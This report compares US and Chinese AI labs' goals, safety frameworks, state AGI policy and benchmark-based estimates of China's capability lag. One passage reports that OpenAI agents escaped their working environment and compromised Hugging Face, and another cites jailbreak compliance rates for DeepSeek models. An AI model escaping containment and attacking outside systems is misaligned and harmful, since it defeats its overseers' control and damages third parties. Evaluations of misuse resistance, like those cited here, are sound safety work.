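All five US labs have published a safety framework: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. The research organisation METR counted twelve companies worldwide with such frameworks in 2025, none of them Chinese. Each company writes its own framework and can change it, and no one outside the company can force it to comply.

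Chinese companies have signed similar promises. Open Philanthropy notes that 16 companies signed frontier safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, each promising to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among them, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate domestic pledge to test their models for severe threats, set up safety teams and be open about risks.

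According to Anthropic's May paper, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants Washington to restrict them, so it has an interest in the comparison. The labs may also have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't check whether a lab has honoured a pledge if it keeps its results private.

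Anthropic also cites tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the US models used for comparison. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, but Anthropic says an independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 found a similar pattern for requests about weapons of mass destruction.

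These are large differences in how well the models resist misuse. They are weaker evidence of whether a lab is prepared for a system that escapes human control, the danger Amodei and Pachocki stress most. Because both models are open-weight, users can also remove any safeguards the lab has added.

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tries to compare companies as a whole in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Eight outside experts then graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba each got a D or a D-minus. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophe or loss of control.

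There are good reasons to treat these grades as rough. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, so it is not neutral about what a responsible company does. The experts rely heavily on what companies disclose, which favours those that write long safety documents in English. The institute acknowledged in an earlier edition that Chinese companies face binding rules at home and may therefore put less into voluntary ones. Still, a bias towards American companies would not easily explain why xAI and Meta did so badly. SmarterX's host, Paul Roetzer, has also observed that Meta has not volunteered its models for outside evaluation.

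Decisions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) relays OpenAI's account that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The framework OpenAI had already published did not prevent the escape, but the pause is still some evidence that the company's warnings affect what it does.

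In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that staff at the four companies were petitioning for the US government's help with a plan to slow AI down. According to SmarterX, the tools the petition calls for do not exist yet.

### The 2026 proposals to limit the pace

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He was worried partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

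*AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) highlights the proposal in Amodei's November essay for a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds the next generation of AI. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit to itself.

OpenAI's proposal depends on a measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on 22 November that labs should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity comes from the loss, which is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

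L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token)

Perplexity = e^L

N is the number of tokens in the test text. Lower loss and perplexity are better. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight every time, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8. If that probability rises to one in seven, the loss falls to about 1.95 and the perplexity to 7.

Pachocki thinks most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mainly make use of what the model has already learned. He published OpenAI's scores going back to GPT-3.5, although he acknowledged this would show competitors where the company stood.

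On 30 November, Altman and Brockman built on this by proposing that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that a lab show it has adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. But as Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

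Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but said it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete pacing system would need to make up for. He also stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

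A lab that had reached a limit on loss could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, and the limit might redirect progress without slowing it. Labs also split text into tokens differently, so they would have to agree on a common test text and a common unit, such as bytes, before anyone could compare their scores.

No Chinese lab appears to have responded publicly by early December, when Altman and Brockman's post was only a few days old. Chinese labs would be easy to include in one respect, because if a lab publishes a pretrained model's weights, anyone with the hardware can measure the model's loss without the lab's cooperation. But a lab cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so any check on safeguards would have to come before release.

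If only US labs slowed down, they would lose some of their lead. Anthropic estimates that lead at six to nine months, so a year-long pause would erase it if Chinese labs kept up their pace. Chinese labs might slow down too, because they learn partly from US models and would have less to learn from if the frontier advanced more slowly. In a September 2026 policy post, OpenAI calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and assumes that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier.

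### How each side describes the other country

Anthropic has the most detailed position on China of any US lab. Its May paper imagines two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened export controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling US models without permission, and democracies have a commanding lead. In the other, Washington has done neither, and the Chinese Communist Party helps set the rules for AI and uses the best models for automated repression. The company wants democracies to lead by 12 to 24 months. It says it objects to authoritarian government, not to the Chinese people, and that it supports safety talks with Chinese experts.

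In July Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum that the US lead averaged six to nine months. He said it could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Chhabra also said that virtually all of China's leading labs were distilling US models, and that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped them do it.

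These arguments suit Anthropic commercially, because tighter controls would hold back its competitors. But the company has also turned customers away. Chhabra (2025) said in Senate testimony that in September 2025 Anthropic became the only frontier AI company to refuse service to companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted regions.

Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs are close behind, US companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. In its view, a long lead would leave time for caution. This argument is weakened by the fact that US labs also race against one another, and Amodei himself blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom".

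*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Amodei fears AI could support a global dictatorship, yet wants his company to help the US government because he fears that China would build one.

Other US companies have made the race with China part of their lobbying. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. It said "America Must Win the AI War". Wang joined Meta later that year to lead its superintelligence work.

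Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke (2025) say in The Wire China that US companies have invoked the race to ask for new energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation, and they quote OpenAI's warning that otherwise "America loses". Not everyone in the US industry agrees with Anthropic. Parekh notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company would like to sell chips to China, has disagreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all year.

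Chinese founders mostly talk about the United States as the place where new AI ideas come from and where the best chips are. In his July 2024 interview, Liang said money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. He also said the real gap was between originality and imitation, and that China could not follow forever. This is a kind of national ambition, but neither Liang nor the researchers who discussed China's chances at AGI-Next presented the United States as a danger to the world.

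Their restraint is hard to interpret because Chinese executives have little freedom to discuss politics in public and no equivalent of a Senate hearing where they could press for restrictions on a foreign competitor. Chinese officials are less restrained. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political system. According to ABC News, he gave Claude and GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find and exploit security flaws.

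### Are the goals really different?

The leading labs arguably want nearly the same thing and only talk about it differently. DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI all expect AI to help build better AI, and MiniMax describes the steps towards AGI almost exactly as OpenAI did. Companies in both countries promise to share the benefits and use AGI to attract investors. US companies say more about China partly because it helps them in Washington. Where DeepSeek and OpenAI are based probably explains some of the difference in how they talk about their goals.

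Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke took a different view in 2025, arguing that China was not racing towards AGI and that the real race was between US companies. Their evidence was mainly about government policy, and their argument is no longer convincing as a description of the labs, because DeepSeek and Z.ai have both since presented AGI to investors as their goal. But they were right that many Chinese companies have other goals. Baidu's founder doesn't see the point of one AI that does everything, and no head of a leading US lab says anything similar.

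The evidence that US and Chinese labs' goals really differ is strongest on danger, where the companies have acted differently. OpenAI paused work on its best models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures that help their competitors, and all five US labs have written down which capabilities would be too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Chinese labs have made promises but have shown outsiders much less. This difference may be partly due to circumstances, since a company in the lead can more easily slow down and has more dangerous models to worry about. Some Chinese labs might become more cautious if they caught up.

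## Is the Chinese government racing to AGI?

The Chinese government is probably not racing to AGI, judging by the public evidence up to early December 2026. It wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, has set targets for how widely people and businesses use the technology, and is working urgently to make its own chips. But it has announced no target or date for AGI, which it treats as something for researchers to explore. The US government has not set an AGI target either, though it talks much more openly about winning a race.

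### What the Chinese documents say

The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in theory by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also called for the core AI industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and related industries more than 10 trillion.

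The planners wrote openly about competition, including "first-mover advantage", but they meant AI as a whole. The plan's one passing mention of general AI is a phrase Chan translates as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories". Because the phrase is about theory, "general AI" more likely means AGI there than a versatile product, but it is only one research topic in a very long plan.

The Politburo's April 2023 reference to AGI was just as short. In Heide's translation, it said that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence" and that officials should build an innovation ecosystem and guard against risks. The meeting was about the economy. In *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, Irene and Westgarth quote the preceding lines of the official summary, which are about electric vehicles, charging stations and the power grid.

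The term could have either meaning here. ChatGPT was five months old, and the leaders may just have wanted Chinese equivalents. But Heide quotes the state-run *Economic Daily*, which defined general AI as having "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", a description closer to AGI than to a chatbot.

Xi Jinping led a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, the first since 2018. The headline of the official report, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), urges officials to "Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications". Chan notes that Xi did not mention AGI.

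Four months later, the State Council published AI Plus, its programme to spread AI through the economy. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) translates the programme, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its main target is for adoption of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and home appliances. According to Chan, the programme does not refer directly to AGI.

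The target is easy to misread. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes it as integrating AI into 90% of China's economy, which would be far more ambitious than getting people to use AI phones and software agents. The official text doesn't say whether the 90% refers to people, businesses or devices, so officials have a lot of freedom in choosing what to count when they report the result. In any case, China could meet the target without anyone building AGI.

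Local governments have adopted the same figure. Chongqing, a city of more than 30 million people, set a target of adoption above 90% by 2030 in its July AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (重庆市人民政府, 2026).

The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, gives AI much more space than the previous one did. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, reports 30 mentions, presumably counted by a different method, but agrees that AI has become much more prominent.

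The sentence about general AI is in a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. In a translation published by the Austrian chamber of commerce, WKO, the government promises to encourage several technologies, including AI agents and robots, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The next sentence is about "general-purpose large language models", which companies were already selling. The planners would hardly need to explore pathways towards models they treated as already existing, so "AGI" is probably the better translation. The state news agency Xinhua also uses "artificial general intelligence" in its English report, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

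Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina forum, disagrees and prefers the term "general-purpose AI". The five-year plan includes general AI, but she points out that the government's annual work report, which was published at the same time and sets priorities for the year, does not mention it.

The plan is more definite in its box on frontier science. Under brain research, the planners say they will "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This almost certainly means more than a better chatbot, so the government does want scientists to work on something like AGI. But the line comes at the end of a list that is mostly about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and the goal has no date or budget.

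Some coverage makes the plan sound more like a crash programme for AI than it is. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help China become a global leader in AI and other technologies. In the WKO translation, the equivalent phrase, "unconventional measures", applies to a list that includes chips, machine tools and basic software. AI appears in the next section, on frontier research.

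### What the US government says it wants

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Its stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in Chorzempa). JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) summarises the plan's priorities as faster innovation at the frontier, more energy and infrastructure, and secure supply chains. The plan also covers adoption by businesses and government agencies, and exports of American AI systems. It does not set a date for AGI.

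Later federal statements have continued in the same way. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. In practice, the mission resembles the science part of AI Plus more than a project to build AGI. The next month, an order against state AI laws described the country as in a race with adversaries for supremacy.

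The Biden administration seems to have taken the idea of a race to AGI more seriously. According to JPMorganChase, the administration assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China got there first, so it put more weight on restricting China's access to technology. The bank's analysts think US policy no longer rests on any single assumption about how AI will develop. In late 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI, but Congress has not set one up.

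The two governments' stated aims are closer than talk of a race suggests. Chorzempa finds that both want faster development and wider use, and both favour open models despite the risks. The main difference he sees is that the US plan mostly removes obstacles for companies, while China's gives the government a larger role in supplying chips, computing power and data.

### The case that Beijing is not racing

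Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that the "goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI". He argued that they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices (Chan, 2026). Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke made a similar case in The Wire China in 2025. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers considered current methods a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

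Chan is a fellow at Brookings, and the Brookings commentary overlaps so heavily with his testimony that the two are best counted as one opinion. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also concludes that Beijing is prioritizing practical uses. But these analysts have all read much the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent findings would be.

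Chan's best evidence is what the Chinese government has done. A government racing to AGI would want its labs to have the best chips immediately. But when the US allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China, the Chinese government limited imports to protect domestic chipmakers. It has not taken over Alibaba's or Tencent's data centres to create one enormous computing cluster. It also encourages labs to publish their models, although in October 2026 it proposed export controls on some AI technologies.

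The import limits are the most convincing of these, because the government is accepting less computing power for Chinese labs now in the hope of a stronger chip industry later. This is good evidence against a sprint to build AGI in the next year or two, but much weaker evidence against a longer race. A government that wanted AGI in the 2030s and did not trust American suppliers might make the same choice.

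Chan himself describes China's effort to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like". Those chips would be useful for AGI, but also for phones, weapons and ordinary cloud computing. The five-year plan also includes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. If the government built one and reserved it for a few labs, the case that it is racing to AGI would be much stronger.

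### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's stated goal is AGI, so a large government investment in the company might show that the government shares that goal. DeepSeek's funding deal looked like such an investment at first. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the "check came from the Chinese government" and that the lead investor was the Big Fund, the state's main chip investment fund.

In the completed deal, the largest investor was Liang Wenfeng himself, not the Big Fund, the South China Morning Post reported in June. Company records from July list another state fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, as a direct shareholder. *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026), a report from the *Securities Times* (证券时报), puts its stake in DeepSeek at 0.28%. The Information put the fund's investment at 1 billion yuan, or about 2% of the round.

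The state fund did get unusual terms: it received votes and could sell its shares at any time, while the other outside investors received no votes and accepted a five-year ban on selling. Its 0.28% stake is too small to outvote any major shareholder, so perhaps the government wanted a formal connection to an important company, or DeepSeek wanted to show that it had official support, neither of which requires a plan to build AGI.

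We can infer even less from indirect ownership. Several large state-controlled banks have small stakes through a national fund for green development, but so do a luggage maker and a vitamin company through other investment vehicles. State-owned companies also took part in the second round, with Yicai Global listing China Telecom and China Mobile among the investors. Both run data centres and sell cloud services, so they have commercial reasons to want a link with DeepSeek.

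The company records are good evidence of who owns DeepSeek, but not of why each investor bought in. The US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, a far larger share than the Chinese fund has in DeepSeek. That purchase showed that Washington cared about making chips at home. The investment in DeepSeek likewise shows that Beijing considers the company important, but Beijing could value it only for its cheap, widely used models, even if it isn't racing to AGI.

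### Local programmes and state-backed institutes

Some parts of the Chinese state have been paying for work on general AI for years. Irene and Westgarth report that Beijing's city government began funding an "AGI Innovation Park" in 2021. After the Politburo meeting in 2023, the city published measures to promote general AI. Heide describes plans to give local labs more training data and subsidised computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a city supercomputing centre.

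Chan thinks these local policies use "general AI" to mean little more than AI, and most of the measures would help any company that trains a large model. But the city also wanted research on reasoning, on systems that act independently and on alternative routes to general AI, and it took an interest in alignment, so at least some of the officials who drafted the measures seem to have had AGI in mind.

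The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is much clearer about its goal. Song-Chun Zhu returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found it. A profile of the institute in World Robot Conference's *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards General Artificial Intelligence", 2026) describes its official support. In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University set up a national key laboratory for general AI, and the education ministry backed a programme that Zhu started to train researchers. In 2024 his team presented Tong Tong, a virtual little girl that it calls the world's first general intelligent person, and the city government mentioned her in its annual report.

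Chan also lists a general AI institute in Chongqing and a new research centre at a university in Hefei. These institutes are the best evidence that the Chinese state supports work on AGI, because AGI is their declared purpose, but they are weak evidence of a race. According to Chan, BIGAI is trying to build AGI by imitating the brain, while DeepSeek and the US labs are mostly scaling up language models. A government can fund a few unusual research groups in case one of them is right, as many governments do with nuclear fusion, without expecting results soon.

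### How much can public documents show?

The absence of an AGI target does not prove that China's leaders don't want AGI. A government might hide a military programme or a private conviction that AGI is close. JPMorganChase points out that neither the Chinese nor the US government has much incentive to reveal its progress or its difficulties. China's official plans also deliberately leave a lot vague so that ministries and provinces can adapt them.

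But a secret programme on the scale of the leading US labs would be hard to hide, because it would need enormous numbers of scarce chips, a lot of electricity and many well-known researchers, who would have to leave their current jobs. Chan adds that if Beijing wanted to conceal an interest in AGI, it would probably stop company founders from talking about it.

Published plans also matter, whatever the leaders privately believe. AI Safety in China explains that five-year plans influence budgets and officials' incentives. An official in Chongqing can expect to be asked about the 90% adoption target, but probably not about the city's progress toward AGI.

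China's leaders may also change their minds. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described what policy advisers thought in 2025, and Chan testified before most of 2026's progress in AI. If officials have since decided that AGI is close, that may show up in chip imports or computing projects before it appears in a national plan.

### How Beijing can influence company goals

The Chinese government can influence whether a lab pursues or abandons AGI without ordering it to. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argues in the DigiChina forum that the government makes some choices easier than others, and that companies often adjust before they have to.

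For example, China's finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20% price advantage when government buyers compare bids. If this works as a simple discount, a foreign competitor would have to bid less than 80 million yuan to beat a Chinese supplier's bid of 100 million on price. Sun says that compatibility with Chinese chips has become practically a requirement for large public contracts, and that Z.ai adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the five-year plan was finished. Some data centres that use Chinese chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half.

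State and bank funding pushes in a similar direction. Chan mentions a new $138 billion national venture fund whose major targets include robots and other physical uses of AI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, also writing for DigiChina, reports that some big Chinese banks aim to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. A lab with a product for factories or hospitals can probably justify its work to these lenders more easily than one that wants several years to look for a new learning method.

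The government can also influence AI companies through its control over stock listings. Companies must register with China's securities regulator to list in Shanghai, and since 2023 mainland companies have also had to file with it before they list in Hong Kong. In 2020 regulators halted the listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before its shares were due to start trading, so founders know that regulators can block a listing. DeepSeek and Moonshot are both preparing to list. There is no public sign that the regulator has objected to their talk of AGI, and Z.ai has already listed with AGI as its founding purpose.

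Limits on foreign chips may affect AGI research most, because labs that are short of computing power tend to put serving customers ahead of large experiments. Beijing's import restrictions add to that shortage at the companies that say they want AGI.

Companies also watch for political signals. Xi met Liang in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang invited MiniMax's chief executive to a meeting in early 2026, weeks after the company listed. Costigan's impression is that Chinese labs know they are allowed to talk about AGI as long as it doesn't become the country's only approach to AI. Unlike most start-up founders, Liang could ignore many of the financial incentives because his hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early work.

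### How Washington's powers compare

The US government has fewer ways than China's to influence its labs' goals, and US labs depend less on government money. Private investors and large technology companies pay for most of their work. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These were useful revenue but far too little to fund frontier model training. When a company lists its shares, the US securities regulator mainly checks that the company has told investors the truth about its business and risks, and does not consider whether the business serves a national plan.

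The US government probably influences American labs' plans mainly by affecting what they can build and where they can sell. JPMorganChase describes efforts to speed up energy permits for data centres and reduce regulation. The president announced the Stargate project at the White House, but the hundreds of billions of dollars it commits to AI infrastructure are private. Export controls restrict the labs' Chinese competitors and stop American chipmakers from selling freely to China.

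The US government can make demands of the labs too, though it has used this power cautiously. In 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. As of early December 2026, no federal law required a lab to get approval before releasing a model. By contrast, since 2023 Chinese companies have needed official permission to offer chatbots to the public.

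## How many months behind are the best Chinese models?

In the second half of 2026, the best Chinese models were roughly three to six months behind the best US models that the public could use. An estimate from May put the lag at eight months. Estimates differ mainly because researchers use different tests and different rules for when one model has caught up with another.

### How to turn test scores into months

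To measure the lag between US and Chinese models, researchers need one scale that covers every model since 2023. No single test can provide it, because the leading models of 2026 get nearly full marks on tests that were hard in 2023, and older models would score close to zero on a test hard enough to separate the 2026 models.

Researchers get around this by linking tests through models that took more than one. If models A and B took an old test, and B and C took a newer one, B's two scores show how much harder the newer test is, which lets researchers compare A with C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to do this for many models and tests at once. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, without assuming anything about how quickly AI improves.

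To measure the gap, a researcher takes the score of the best Chinese model on a given day, finds the day when a US model first reached or passed that score, and counts the days in between.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on an index run by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5. US models had passed K2.6's level 153 days, or about five months, before K2.6 came out.

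### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index in that example is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Before combining the results, it corrects for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses gets 25%, so a model that scores 40% has earned only a fifth of the remaining marks.

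Epoch AI calculated China's lag for each day from 2023 to December 2025, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The average lag was seven months, and US developers built every model that led the index in those years.

The lag was longest, at 14 months, just before a Chinese model first matched GPT-4 in May 2024, and its shortest was four months. At the end of the period, no Chinese model had matched OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the lag was back up to about eight months.

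In Epoch's newer calculation, which covers January to May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). This is not a comparison of China with the United States, but the two comparisons are close because the highest-scoring open-weight models of those months were Chinese.

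The estimates of seven months and four months are not directly comparable, because the 2026 calculation has a more generous rule for catching up. Epoch refitted the index many times on random resamples of the test results. If the open-weight model beat an older closed model in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch counted it as having caught up, even if it was probably still the weaker of the two. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

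Epoch also says its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and leading US labs do not always release their best models.

Scores can also change when the models haven't. Epoch's 2025 comparison gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6, two points below o3. The 2026 version gives V3.2 146.5 and o3 147.3, which counts as a match under the one-point rule. On the revised scores, a Chinese model had therefore matched o3 by December 2025.

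### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government's CAISI runs its own tests instead of collecting published scores. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May. It ran the model on chips it rented, used the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. All the models worked with the same software and similar limits on how much text they could process.

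The evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five areas. Two were held out, meaning their questions are private, so labs could not easily have trained on them.

| Area | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
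| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| | Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI concluded that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted a straight trend line through each country's leading models, and the US line was roughly eight months ahead. But on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

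The scores help explain how both could be true. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. It was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks, but 33 to 39 points behind on the two held-out tests and the cybersecurity test.

CAISI gave each of the five areas equal weight, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one test each. So the three tests on which V4 did worst make up half of these nine benchmarks' total weight, while the three mathematics tests together make up a fifth.

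CAISI's result fits the common suspicion that Chinese labs tune their models to well-known tests. But that can't be the whole explanation, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is based on public hacking challenges and V4 did badly on it too. The three tests also leave the most room for a strong model to pull ahead, whereas both models were close to full marks on the mathematics tests.

CAISI did find that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

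### Is CAISI's choice of tests fair?

Some readers objected that a US agency had found US models to be best on tests that only the US government could run. CAISI says it committed to the full set of benchmarks before seeing any results. The set could still favor US models for some other reason, and outsiders can't check PortBench because CAISI has not published it.

There are also political reasons for suspicion. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI's announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

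Still, the result holds up fairly well. V4 scored 33 points below GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark that belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation rather than CAISI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested V4, on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the institute placed V4 between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which works out to a lag of five to eight and a half months. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the figures are the institute's.

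CAISI's earlier evaluations followed a similar pattern. In September 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models and four US models on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software and cybersecurity, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

Two months later, CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. Kimi scored 93% on the SMT mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 92%. But on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Kimi scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Even Claude Opus 4, more than five months older than Kimi, did better on software and hacking tasks. CAISI did not convert these scores into months, and a single figure would have hidden the difference between mathematics and hacking.

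The agency's next overall estimate was lower. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both no more than two months old. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, below the 60% that CAISI had measured for the older Opus 4.6.

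The change from eight months to six is not reliable evidence of Chinese progress because CAISI used different sets of tests, though it may well have fixed each set in advance. The July results include a new hacking benchmark and have no score for ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest tests.

### What a gap of 460 points means

CAISI's overall scores come from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who take exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. The probability that a model solves a task is:

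p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is about 73%, and if it is two units above, about 88%. CAISI has a large table of which models solved which tasks, and it looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit the table.

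The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI then rescales ability so that a 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in odds, as in chess ratings.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points:

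10^(460/400) ≈ 14

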